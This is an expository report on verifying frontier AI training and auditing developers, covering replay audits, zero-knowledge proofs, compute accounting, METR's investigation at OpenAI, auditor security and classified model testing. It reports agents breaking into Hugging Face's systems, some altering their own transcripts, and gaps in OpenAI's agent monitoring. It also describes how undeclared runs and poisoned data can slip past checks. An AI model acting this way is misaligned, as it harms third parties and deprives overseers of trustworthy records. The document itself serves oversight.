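In the main test, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted three falsehoods: an incorrect loss, an incorrect update size and a skipped update. Of the ten steps selected at random, the auditor's program accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the recorded update size was zero but the replay produced about 0.085. Separate checks aimed at the other two falsehoods rejected both, and a control without falsehoods passed. Training took 363 seconds and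 the audit took about 145, or 40% as long, although it stopped at the first failure.

Aiming checks at unusual steps made one kind of cheating easier to catch and another harder. In six 200-step runs with a model of the same size, the 15% of steps classed as unusual included 9 of the 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of the 15 skipped updates. The researchers then measured the overhead of checking on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using enough checks for a 90% chance of selecting an altered step.

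| Kind of cheating | Uniform checks needed | Targeted checks needed | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate altered at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Learning rate altered at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| Updates skipped at 5 steps | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

The researchers chose these numbers using their knowledge of where they had planted the alterations. A real auditor wouldn't know this, and a developer that knew the ranking rule could try to report unremarkable figures. The uniform draw seems the safer default for a high-stakes audit, perhaps with some targeted checks added.

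ReplayAudit requires the replay to match bit for bit, with no tolerance for numerical differences. All 2,100 steps replayed on models of 7 billion to 14 billion weights matched. The auditor needs the same type of chip and the same software as the developer, who must use slower methods of calculation throughout the run. With the 7-billion-weight model, recording added 13% to 50% to the training time, depending on text length. Almost all of that came from the slower calculation, while computing and storing the commitments added less than 1%.

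Even 13% would be a large expense for a leading developer. Other estimates are lower, and a developer could avoid the cost by accepting a tolerance, but that would weaken the check.

The auditor sees the reported loss and update size for every step, and the company must also open the training data, checkpoints and intermediate states for each stretch that the auditor replays. This can include steps that the draw did not select, because a replay has to start from the nearest earlier checkpoint. The prototype also used publicly known salts, so its commitments don't reliably hide anything. A developer of a leading model would have to use secret salts and keep the replay inside the boundary. The auditor would still learn more about the training method than most of the developer's staff know.

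*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that reduces how much a developer must disclose by checking the training during the run. It records a small fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, links the records into a signed chain, and immediately replays a random 1% of updates on the developer's machines. An outsider can later check the chain without repeating the training. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, the software caught undeclared data almost every time there was enough of it for effective poisoning. For the largest model, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

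In practice, its security depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own computers but that the developer must not be able to alter or imitate. At an isolated site, the developer controls every machine, so an auditor should hesitate to rely on this without some independent check of the hardware.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a proof of training as a proof that a developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, revealing nothing else about the model or the data. An auditor could check such a proof outside the air gap, which would remove much of the conflict between auditing and secrecy.

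These proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that $A \times B = C$, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about 69 billion small multiplications. An auditor can instead pick a random column of zeros and ones, $r$, and test whether

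$$A(Br) = Cr,$$

which takes about 50 million. If $C$ is wrong anywhere, a random $r$ exposes the error at least half the time, so 20 tests leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing it.

The auditor still sees all three matrices in this simple test. A zero-knowledge proof uses more elaborate random tests on committed values and masks the answers so that they reveal only whether the equations hold. Checking the proof is quick, but producing it is very slow because the developer's software must turn the whole training step into equations over whole numbers and account for every intermediate value.

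The largest model whose training steps anyone has proved in this way has 13 billion weights, and that was only for LoRA fine-tuning, in which most of those weights stay fixed. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that proving one step on a single training example took 249 seconds, plus 554 seconds to compute the commitments. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey by the ReplayAudit team, says that for models of this kind, proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds each, proving a million steps would take one processor almost eight years, and a real training step uses far more than one example.

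Proofs that cover changes to all of a model's weights have reached only much smaller models. *zkDL* (2023) took less than a second per step for a network with 10 million weights, but *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 system that needed about 15 minutes per step for a small image-recognition network. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found replay about 220 times more efficient than that system on a version of the same network, though the auditor has to see the data.

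Proving only a random sample of steps would help, but not enough. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as the step it covers, proving 3% of the steps takes 30 times as much computation as the entire run.

Liang and colleagues describe a faster method, in which the developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the calculation that the researchers measured took 131 seconds to prove. Such a proof could tie a published score to a particular checkpoint without releasing the weights, but it shows nothing about how the developer trained the model.

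In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) think that proofs of training are feasible for leading models. They object that existing systems prove a whole-number approximation of the training rather than the floating-point arithmetic that the chips perform. Their design would check the floating-point arithmetic itself, but only at randomly chosen points, using codes that the developer commits to during the run. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, whereas other researchers had earlier estimated roughly 500,000 times the original cost.

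Nobody has built the design, and it does not yet cover reinforcement learning or training over several sites. The 2–10% figure also excludes making the proofs when an auditor asks for them. The authors expect a usable prototype to take about three years. Until then, an auditor of a leading model will have to rely on replay.

### Harmful data and unrecorded runs

A correct replay shows that the developer trained on the data it committed to, but not whether that data was poisoned. Xia and colleagues included a case with poisoned committed data in a simulation of their audit, and the detection rate was zero, as they had expected. The auditor still has to search the committed corpus for harmful material.

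An auditor also cannot use the records of one run to rule out other runs. Comparing the released weights with the final commitment can catch a simple substitution, but a developer could secretly train a second model for its own use. It could also use an undeclared model to write training data for the declared one. The declared run would then replay perfectly, even though its records omitted the undeclared model's role.

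To narrow this gap, the auditor can account for all the computing the site could have done, not only the run the developer declared. If a site has 20,000 chips and the audit covers 90 days, the auditor has 1.8 million chip-days to account for.

| Use (illustrative figures) | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| The declared run, including abandoned stretches | 1,200,000 |
| Smaller experiments | 300,000 |
| Evaluations and monitoring | 150,000 |
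| Repairs and idle time | 100,000 |
| Unexplained | 50,000 |
| Total | 1,800,000 |

The unexplained part is less than 3% of the total. The auditor can judge whether it matters by comparing it with the computation used to train a known model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, at about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, that is about 1.1 million chip-days, and the unexplained part is less than 5% of that. This would rule out training a second model of that size, but not training a much smaller model or extensively training an existing one further.

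The other rows need checking too, because a developer could hide a run by overstating its experiments or idle time. Electricity meters would help show whether chips reported as idle were working. The auditor can check the experiments the same way as the main run, by asking for records and replaying a sample.

Cankaya doubts that totals of this kind are enough when the two sides are rival states, and proposes recording every job instead. Devices on the network cables would capture the traffic between machines and give the verifier only commitments to it. The developer would keep the recorded traffic and later bring random samples into an air-gapped room, where trusted equipment would rerun the work and release only an answer in an agreed form. The proposal is a draft, and Cankaya invites corrections. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want similar devices, because without independent evidence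 a developer could commit to a consistent record of work it never did. They note that such devices cannot capture traffic between chips inside the same machine.

Another approach is to rule out large-scale training without examining each job. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that answering users naturally divides into separate compartments, while training a leading model cannot be divided this way. It proposes protocols for checking that a data centre's work is divided like this, without revealing what the work is. These protocols could help check a developer's claim that it uses a site only to serve customers.

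None of these measures covers a site the auditor doesn't know about. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) addresses this by monitoring the chips. Each chip would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights it was working on, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explains each snapshot. Authorities would also track the supply of chips to prevent anyone from secretly assembling a large cluster. An auditor can't set up such a system alone, but can compare the serial numbers of the chips at the isolated site with the developer's purchase records and ask where the remaining chips are.

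## Bringing auditors into the isolated site

To replay part of a run or count chips, outsiders must work inside the boundary, sometimes for weeks. Two exercises at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show what a leading developer was willing to accept. OpenAI's offices are not air-gapped, so the visitors had conveniences that would be hard to provide at a sealed site. But an auditor at a sealed site would face the same questions about what to examine and what to publish.

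### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation as well as its findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR.

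The two sides reached their agreement on 29 July, the day the first visit began. It listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour, and set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July.

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. It also left out three topics that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

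The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data, and OpenAI supplied more several times. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The three METR researchers used about $400,000 worth of model access in six days, or roughly $22,000 per person per day.

OpenAI had planned only the first of the three visits.

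| Visit | Transcripts available | What the visit added |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion | A first report, which raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together |
| 5–6 August | The same set | Answers to those questions, further experiments, and approximate times for the agents' individual actions |
| 15–16 August | Another 1,196, some of them already in the first set, from agents that had used a shared message board | Nearly complete coverage, and a much expanded and revised report |

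OpenAI had selected the first set of transcripts because they mentioned things connected with the attack, so the researchers could not tell from them how many agents had stayed out of it. The selection rule for the third visit was more neutral and covered any agent that had used the message board during the period. By the end, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

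They also tested whether the final set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor can use the same check wherever two records cover the same events. If 3% of the messages had no matching transcript, the chance of finding a match for all 100 would be

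$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05,$$

so a perfect score would be good evidence that less than 3% was missing.

The extra visits also corrected misunderstandings. The researchers had thought one word in the messages referred to a stage in the agents' project, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent. If the work had stopped after two days, as planned, the published report might have included that mistake.

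OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the researchers noticed no sign that it had, but some agents had altered small parts of their own transcripts. Before relying on a record, an auditor should therefore ask who could have changed it, including the model.

### Reading more than people can read

Three people could not have read this material in six days. Spending ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files would take 194 hours, or about 65 hours per person, not counting the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One of 3 million tokens contains about 2.25 million English words, which would take 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

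The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make its conduct look better than it was.

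Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis also created a conflict of interest, because the model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught it. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

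An auditor could measure some of this unreliability by planting known problems in copies of a few transcripts. If the AI readers find 16 of the 20 planted problems, they probably miss about a fifth of problems of that kind. This would not measure how often they miss kinds of problem that nobody thought to plant.

How fast auditors can work also depends on the developer. OpenAI first let the researchers process 40 million tokens a minute, then 180 million, and finally 400 million. If 1,300 transcripts averaged 3 million tokens each, one pass would take about 98 minutes at the first rate and 10 minutes at the last. The researchers would need another pass for each new question.

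At an air-gapped site, the AI readers and the computers they run on have to be inside the boundary. The developer's own model may already be there, but using it raises the same conflict of interest. An openly published model would be more independent and could be carried in on a disk, though it might be less capable. For an important finding, it would be sensible to use both models and have a person read the passages where they disagree.

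### Whether the terms allowed independence

OpenAI's strongest control was over publication. It agreed at the outset that the researchers could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning. Citing its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase. They also made corrections and changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

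There is a serious argument that terms like these rule out real independence. The company under investigation had set the dates, agreed to the questions, supplied the evidence and decided which non-public facts could be published. METR also depends on developers to invite it back, and it has few comparable rivals. That same summer, Anthropic was planning to have METR review Anthropic's own incidents.

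Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew they might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims and their conclusions on the questions in scope. They also described OpenAI as very forthcoming and the arrangement as a strong precedent.

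The admission supports part of the argument against the terms, because readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher without them. But the main findings were damaging despite OpenAI's control. The report says that about 700 agents joined the attack, and it explains at length why its own evidence might mislead. It also opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. The researchers could have used that statement to warn readers if they and OpenAI had failed to agree on how to describe an important cut.

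METR had accepted stricter terms before. In a review of OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b, an openly published model, METR (2025) disclosed that a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post for the company's "review and approval". That is broader than a right to remove non-public information, because it could also cover opinions. The arrangement was different for Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, which Anthropic wrote and redacted and METR reviewed. METR told readers that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version.

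The limits on scope seem more serious than the redactions. The agreement excluded three questions that a customer or regulator would probably want answered: whether the safeguards had worked, whether the response was adequate and whether training had caused the problem. The researchers also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope. Their work was an independent look at the agents' behaviour, using evidence that OpenAI supplied, and it would be wrong to cite it as an audit of OpenAI's account.

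### A longer exercise with less public detail

A second exercise overlapped with the first two visits. From 21 July to 11 August, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes much deeper access to the company's systems.

| | Investigation of the incident | Test of the monitoring system |
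|---|---|---|
| Outside staff | Three | Two |
| Time | Six days over three visits | Three weeks |
| Material | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied | Internal code and documents, and the monitors' prompts and settings |
| Interviews | Nine researchers | About a dozen researchers and engineers |
| Excluded | Safeguards, OpenAI's response and the effects of training, among others | Changes to the system that were still in progress |
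| Public result | A long report, ten days after the last visit | A short summary of a 61-page internal report, 72 days after the work ended |

Access to the code makes auditors less dependent on the developer's choices. They can read how a system selects its records instead of relying on an employee's description. Three weeks also gives them time to follow up on answers that do not fit the documents.

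The public learned much less. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) notes that METR presented the exercise as a pilot of deep access, not an attempt at full public transparency. This is reasonable, since a detailed account of a monitoring system could help someone evade it. The 61 pages went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff, who could act on them.

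METR had not checked OpenAI's fixes when it published, according to *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Outsiders therefore have an independent finding about the system as it stood on 21 July, but only OpenAI's account of what it did afterward. A return visit of a few days might have let METR check the fixes without making any technical detail public.

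These exercises suggest that a developer may be more willing to offer deeper access when less of the result will be published. That can be a reasonable exchange if the aim is to improve the developer's defences, but it is a poor one if the auditor's main purpose is to inform customers or a regulator who cannot see the private report.

### The auditor as a security risk

An auditor who has seen a developer's secrets becomes another target for people who want them. METR (2026) gave an example in an August notice about attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to publicly available models. They used it for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. METR had received the credits free, so no bill drew attention to the theft.

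In May, other attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to advanced models. Around that time, METR had accidentally left some sensitive model output accessible from outside. An independent researcher found and reported the error. METR investigated with help from an outside security company and believes the attackers did not obtain sensitive information in either incident.

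METR sorts its data into four categories. The most sensitive includes information about training methods and internal incidents, and the second most sensitive includes hidden reasoning and output from unreleased models. In May, some data from the second category was in a database meant for less sensitive material, and rules about who may see each category don't help when somebody misfiles data.

After the incidents, METR hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems, recorded more activity, and tightened its rules on keeping credentials or data on other people's devices. Evaluators that have disclosed nothing are not necessarily safer than METR, whose openness makes it look worse by comparison.

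On-site work reduces this risk because auditors don't need to take the evidence home. If the transcripts stay inside the boundary, a burglar or hacker at the auditor's office can get only what the developer has cleared for release. The developer's main remaining concerns are what auditors carry out or remember, and whether anyone is pressuring them.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has set out precautions for outside evaluators in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The researchers consulted 39 experts, including people from leading developers, and rated several kinds of access by how much each could contribute to theft, tampering and other harms. Google supported the project.

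Permission to change the model's internals was rated the most dangerous, since someone could use it to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Training data was rated high-risk for helping a rival reconstruct the developer's methods. Evaluation results were among the least risky overall but were still rated high-risk for accidental exposure. These ratings are expert judgements meant to be indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical.

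Their precautions assume that evaluators may work remotely, so an air gap changes how much some of them matter.

| Risk | Precautions from Hurel and colleagues | What changes behind an air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Screen the evaluators, log their sessions and use an environment from which they cannot export data | Remote copying is already blocked, so searches at the door matter more |
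| Reconstruction of the training method | Show people only what they need, review their queries and restrict competing use of what they learn | Very little, because auditors can remember what they see |
| Accidental exposure | Train the evaluators, provide secure working environments and require notice of incidents | Notes, drafts and wrongly labelled disks become the main concern |
| Stolen credentials | Require hardware security keys, grant few permissions and assess the evaluator's own security first | A stolen password is of little use to anyone who cannot enter the site |
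| Access that continues after the audit | Make credentials expire automatically and check for dormant accounts | Entry badges must expire too |

A hardware security key, a small device that a person must have with them to log in, is more valuable at a site that trains models offline but has no air gap, because a thief may still be able to log in over another network. For an audit inside an air gap, the simplest secure environment is a guarded room with the developer's terminals and no way to copy files. Auditors would leave their phones and laptops outside.

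Some of these precautions could weaken the audit. If the developer logs every session and reviews every query, it learns what the auditor suspects and how the auditor tests for it. One compromise is for a neutral party to hold the log and open it only if there is evidence of theft. A developer can fairly forbid auditors from passing on secrets, but banning them from working with other developers would leave very few qualified people. Hurel and colleagues' first key recommendation is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

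Vetting is the precaution most likely to cause delay. OpenAI reached its agreement with METR and Redwood nine days after it linked its own agents to the intrusion. A site that follows the SL5 Task Force's draft could not give new auditors its highest clearance that quickly, although it could let them in under escort. Developers and evaluators should therefore agree on a group of people to vet before anything goes wrong.

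### Terms to settle before a visit

The agreement should list the questions the audit covers and those it excludes, and both lists should be public. An incident's cause may lie before the chosen period and its consequences may continue afterwards, so a useful clause would let the auditor follow evidence outside those dates when it bears on an agreed question. The auditor should also be free to say which excluded question matters most, even without having investigated it.

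The auditor should choose the samples, either by writing the selection rule and watching the developer's staff apply it or by running the search personally. The developer should report how many records the rule found, how many were withheld, and why. Part of every sample should be random. It would also help if the developer explained before the visit how each dataset came about, since the researchers at OpenAI needed a second visit partly to find this out.

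The auditor could send tools ahead so the sealed site can inspect them before the visit, include a hash for each file, and check on arrival that the approved versions are installed. The agreement should also guarantee enough computing power and list which AI models may read the evidence. Safety filters can interfere with the analysis. At OpenAI, the company had to provide a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters before the analysis could proceed properly. A trial with harmless data before the visit would reveal such problems.

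Auditors need to take some notes out, but limiting the number of quotations is a crude way to control what leaves the site. A single excerpt could contain a valuable secret, while thirty harmless ones would use up OpenAI's allowance. It would be better to restrict content, for example by barring notes that include training settings or more than a few lines of raw reasoning. If the developer insists on a numerical limit, the auditor should choose the excerpts. A full set of the notes, including those that cannot leave, should stay in a sealed container on site so that the auditor can consult them later.

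Redaction terms should require a reason and a deadline for each cut, and should let the auditor mark where it occurred. The auditor could also lodge a salted commitment to the unredacted report with a third party before the developer redacts anything. The developer keeps the full report inside the boundary, and a court or regulator that later asks for it can check it against the commitment. A vetted outsider could read both versions and settle disputed cuts.

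The right to publish should cover the auditor's conclusions, the terms of access and any disagreement with the developer. It should take effect on a fixed date unless the developer identifies specific information that must stay secret. Without a fixed date, a developer can delay a report until nobody is interested in it. If the findings themselves are too sensitive to publish, the auditor should at least be able to announce that the audit took place, what it covered, and whether the developer has dealt with its main concerns. Legal protection for good-faith work, which Hurel and colleagues also recommend, would make this right easier to use.

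Return visits need a budget and dates from the start, even if the auditor later cancels them. The auditor should be entitled to come back whenever there is new data or a major correction, or the developer announces a fix. Clearances can expire between visits if renewing them is quick. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. A standing agreement would suit that process better than terms negotiated during a crisis.

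The developer must also preserve the evidence until the last visit ends. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and restricted it from research, so the investigators could not test their explanations on it. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but the agreement should specify who can unlock it for a supervised test and how long the developer must keep the model.

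## Testing the model at a secure site or inside protected hardware

Auditors who work on the developer's machines risk revealing their questions to its staff, which is a serious problem when the questions are secret. For example, a government expert who tests whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon reveals some of what the government knows, both by asking the questions and by marking the answers. But the developer does not want to hand over its weights.

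One solution is to send a copy of the model to a secure site run by a government or a neutral body, which the developer must then trust with the weights. The other is for both sides to put their secrets into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides data from the machine's owner and can report which code it ran.

### Taking a copy to a secure site

To transfer the model, the developer simply sends an encrypted copy on disks. Staff at the site decrypt it and check its hash against the developer's commitment. They can then test the model without the developer watching, and destroy the copy when they finish.

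Finding somewhere to run the model is harder. At 2 bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs the full memory of 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each just to hold those weights. Few secure sites have such machines to spare, though governments are adding capacity. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, announced a cloud service for secret nuclear data, built with Amazon Web Services. It presented the service as part of its digital modernisation, so the announcement isn't evidence that anyone tests models there.

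The NNSA began a test of this kind in April 2024, red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by trying to make it reveal dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. The pilot later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings publicly because they were sensitive, but it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

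The work did produce something Anthropic could publish. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic used it to build a classifier that labels conversations as worrying or harmless, and now runs the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic.

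Checking the classifier raised the secrecy problem again, because the NNSA could not release its classified knowledge and Anthropic could not release its users' conversations. Anthropic instead generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, and the NNSA confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

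The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it sounds. Together, the three figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were worrying ones. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have a chance of about

$$0.97^{80} \approx 0.09$$

of flagging none of them. In real use, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

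These figures also describe only the filter, so outsiders still do not know what Claude could have told a weapons designer with the filter off, which is what the NNSA set out to test. But other auditors could copy the method of turning secret findings into a less secret list and testing it on artificial examples.

### Classified testing in 2026

The main US body for testing commercial models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released in May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that "support testing in classified environments", but did not state that any such testing had taken place. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

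A month later, President Trump gave a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

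The government does not have to tell the developer how its model performed, because the order calls for sharing assessments only "as appropriate". As Breaking Defense (2026) points out, a developer can decline to give access but cannot opt out of assessment. The magazine quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objecting to a "classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

Keeping the questions secret is reasonable, since an enemy could learn from them which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous. But that doesn't justify hiding everything else, because officials could publish the number of tests, the scoring method and the rules for an appeal without revealing any questions.

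The US government has so far published very little about its framework for voluntary testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that when the framework was due in August, the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the non-profit's lawsuit of 1 September, which also sought the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. The government quickly released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed almost nothing about the framework's contents. Officials later withheld the key documents.

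In a letter about the new order, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings on leading models. If the reports are accurate, secrecy now extends to ordinary tests as well as classified ones.

A claim that an agency "has access" to a model can be ambiguous. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to every model on the market. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) explains that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Only the second necessarily gives the government a copy, and even then the agency may be using the model rather than auditing it.

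The third has already caused confusion. US intelligence agencies used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems. In June, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. But in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), an unnamed official said that Mythos had found certain weaknesses within hours, which did not mean it could have exploited them so quickly. The difference matters for judging how dangerous Mythos is, but neither the NSA nor Anthropic would comment.

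Even less is public about testing on classified systems in Britain. By April, the NSA's British counterparts had said that they had access to Mythos through the UK AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Their access alone does not show what they tested or on which systems. The institute's own access has since become less certain. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from it, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) cites reports that the institute would not get new models from either company.

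### Who should run the site

The NSA sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

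This would provide a second opinion, and it could start fairly soon because the buildings exist. But the centres work under contract to the Department of Defense, which also includes the NSA. They would be independent of developers but not neutral between a developer and the US government, and a foreign customer or regulator would have little reason to accept their findings. A more neutral site would need joint funding or management, and probably guards that both sides accept. Governments would also be unlikely to share their most secret questions with it.

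A short public record would make the test more useful, no matter who runs the site. It could give the hash of the weights, the dates, the access level, whether the safeguards were off, and the general subjects tested. Someone with access to the released model could later compare its hash with the recorded one, even if the findings stay classified.

### How a trusted execution environment works

Whoever controls an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory. A processor with a trusted execution environment encrypts the memory of one protected area, often called an enclave, so that neither the machine's owner nor its operating system can read it. The processor also holds a secret key that software cannot extract, which it uses to sign an attestation, a record of which code and data the enclave ran. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

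In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working system for testing a model this way. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test program and its questions. The test then goes as follows.

1. A new enclave starts from a software image that everyone can inspect. The processor measures the image, which means computing its hash.
2. The enclave creates a pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt data for the enclave, but the secret key needed for decryption never leaves it.
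3. The processor signs a report containing the image's hash and the public key. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and confirm that the hash belongs to the image they inspected.
4. The developer encrypts the weights and loads them. The auditor does the same with the test program and questions. Neither can read what the other has loaded.
5. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system. The test program produces a single overall result.
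6. The enclave hashes the weights and the test. The processor signs an attestation that ties these hashes to the result, the enclave publishes it in a public log, and the session ends.

Enclaves can also be used before and after the test. Before the test, an enclave can compress a large model to fit the available memory and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. After the test, the developer can serve the model to customers from another enclave that loads only weights with the same hash as the tested model. Each reply then comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score.

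### The prototype's speed and cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly published model with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no access to a GPU, so the model ran on four CPU cores with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, XSum has news stories to summarize, and ToxicChat has messages that may provoke offensive replies. They repeated the tests without an enclave on four and eight cores, and on a GPU with the uncompressed model.

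| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU, correct answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum, similarity to a reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat, toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

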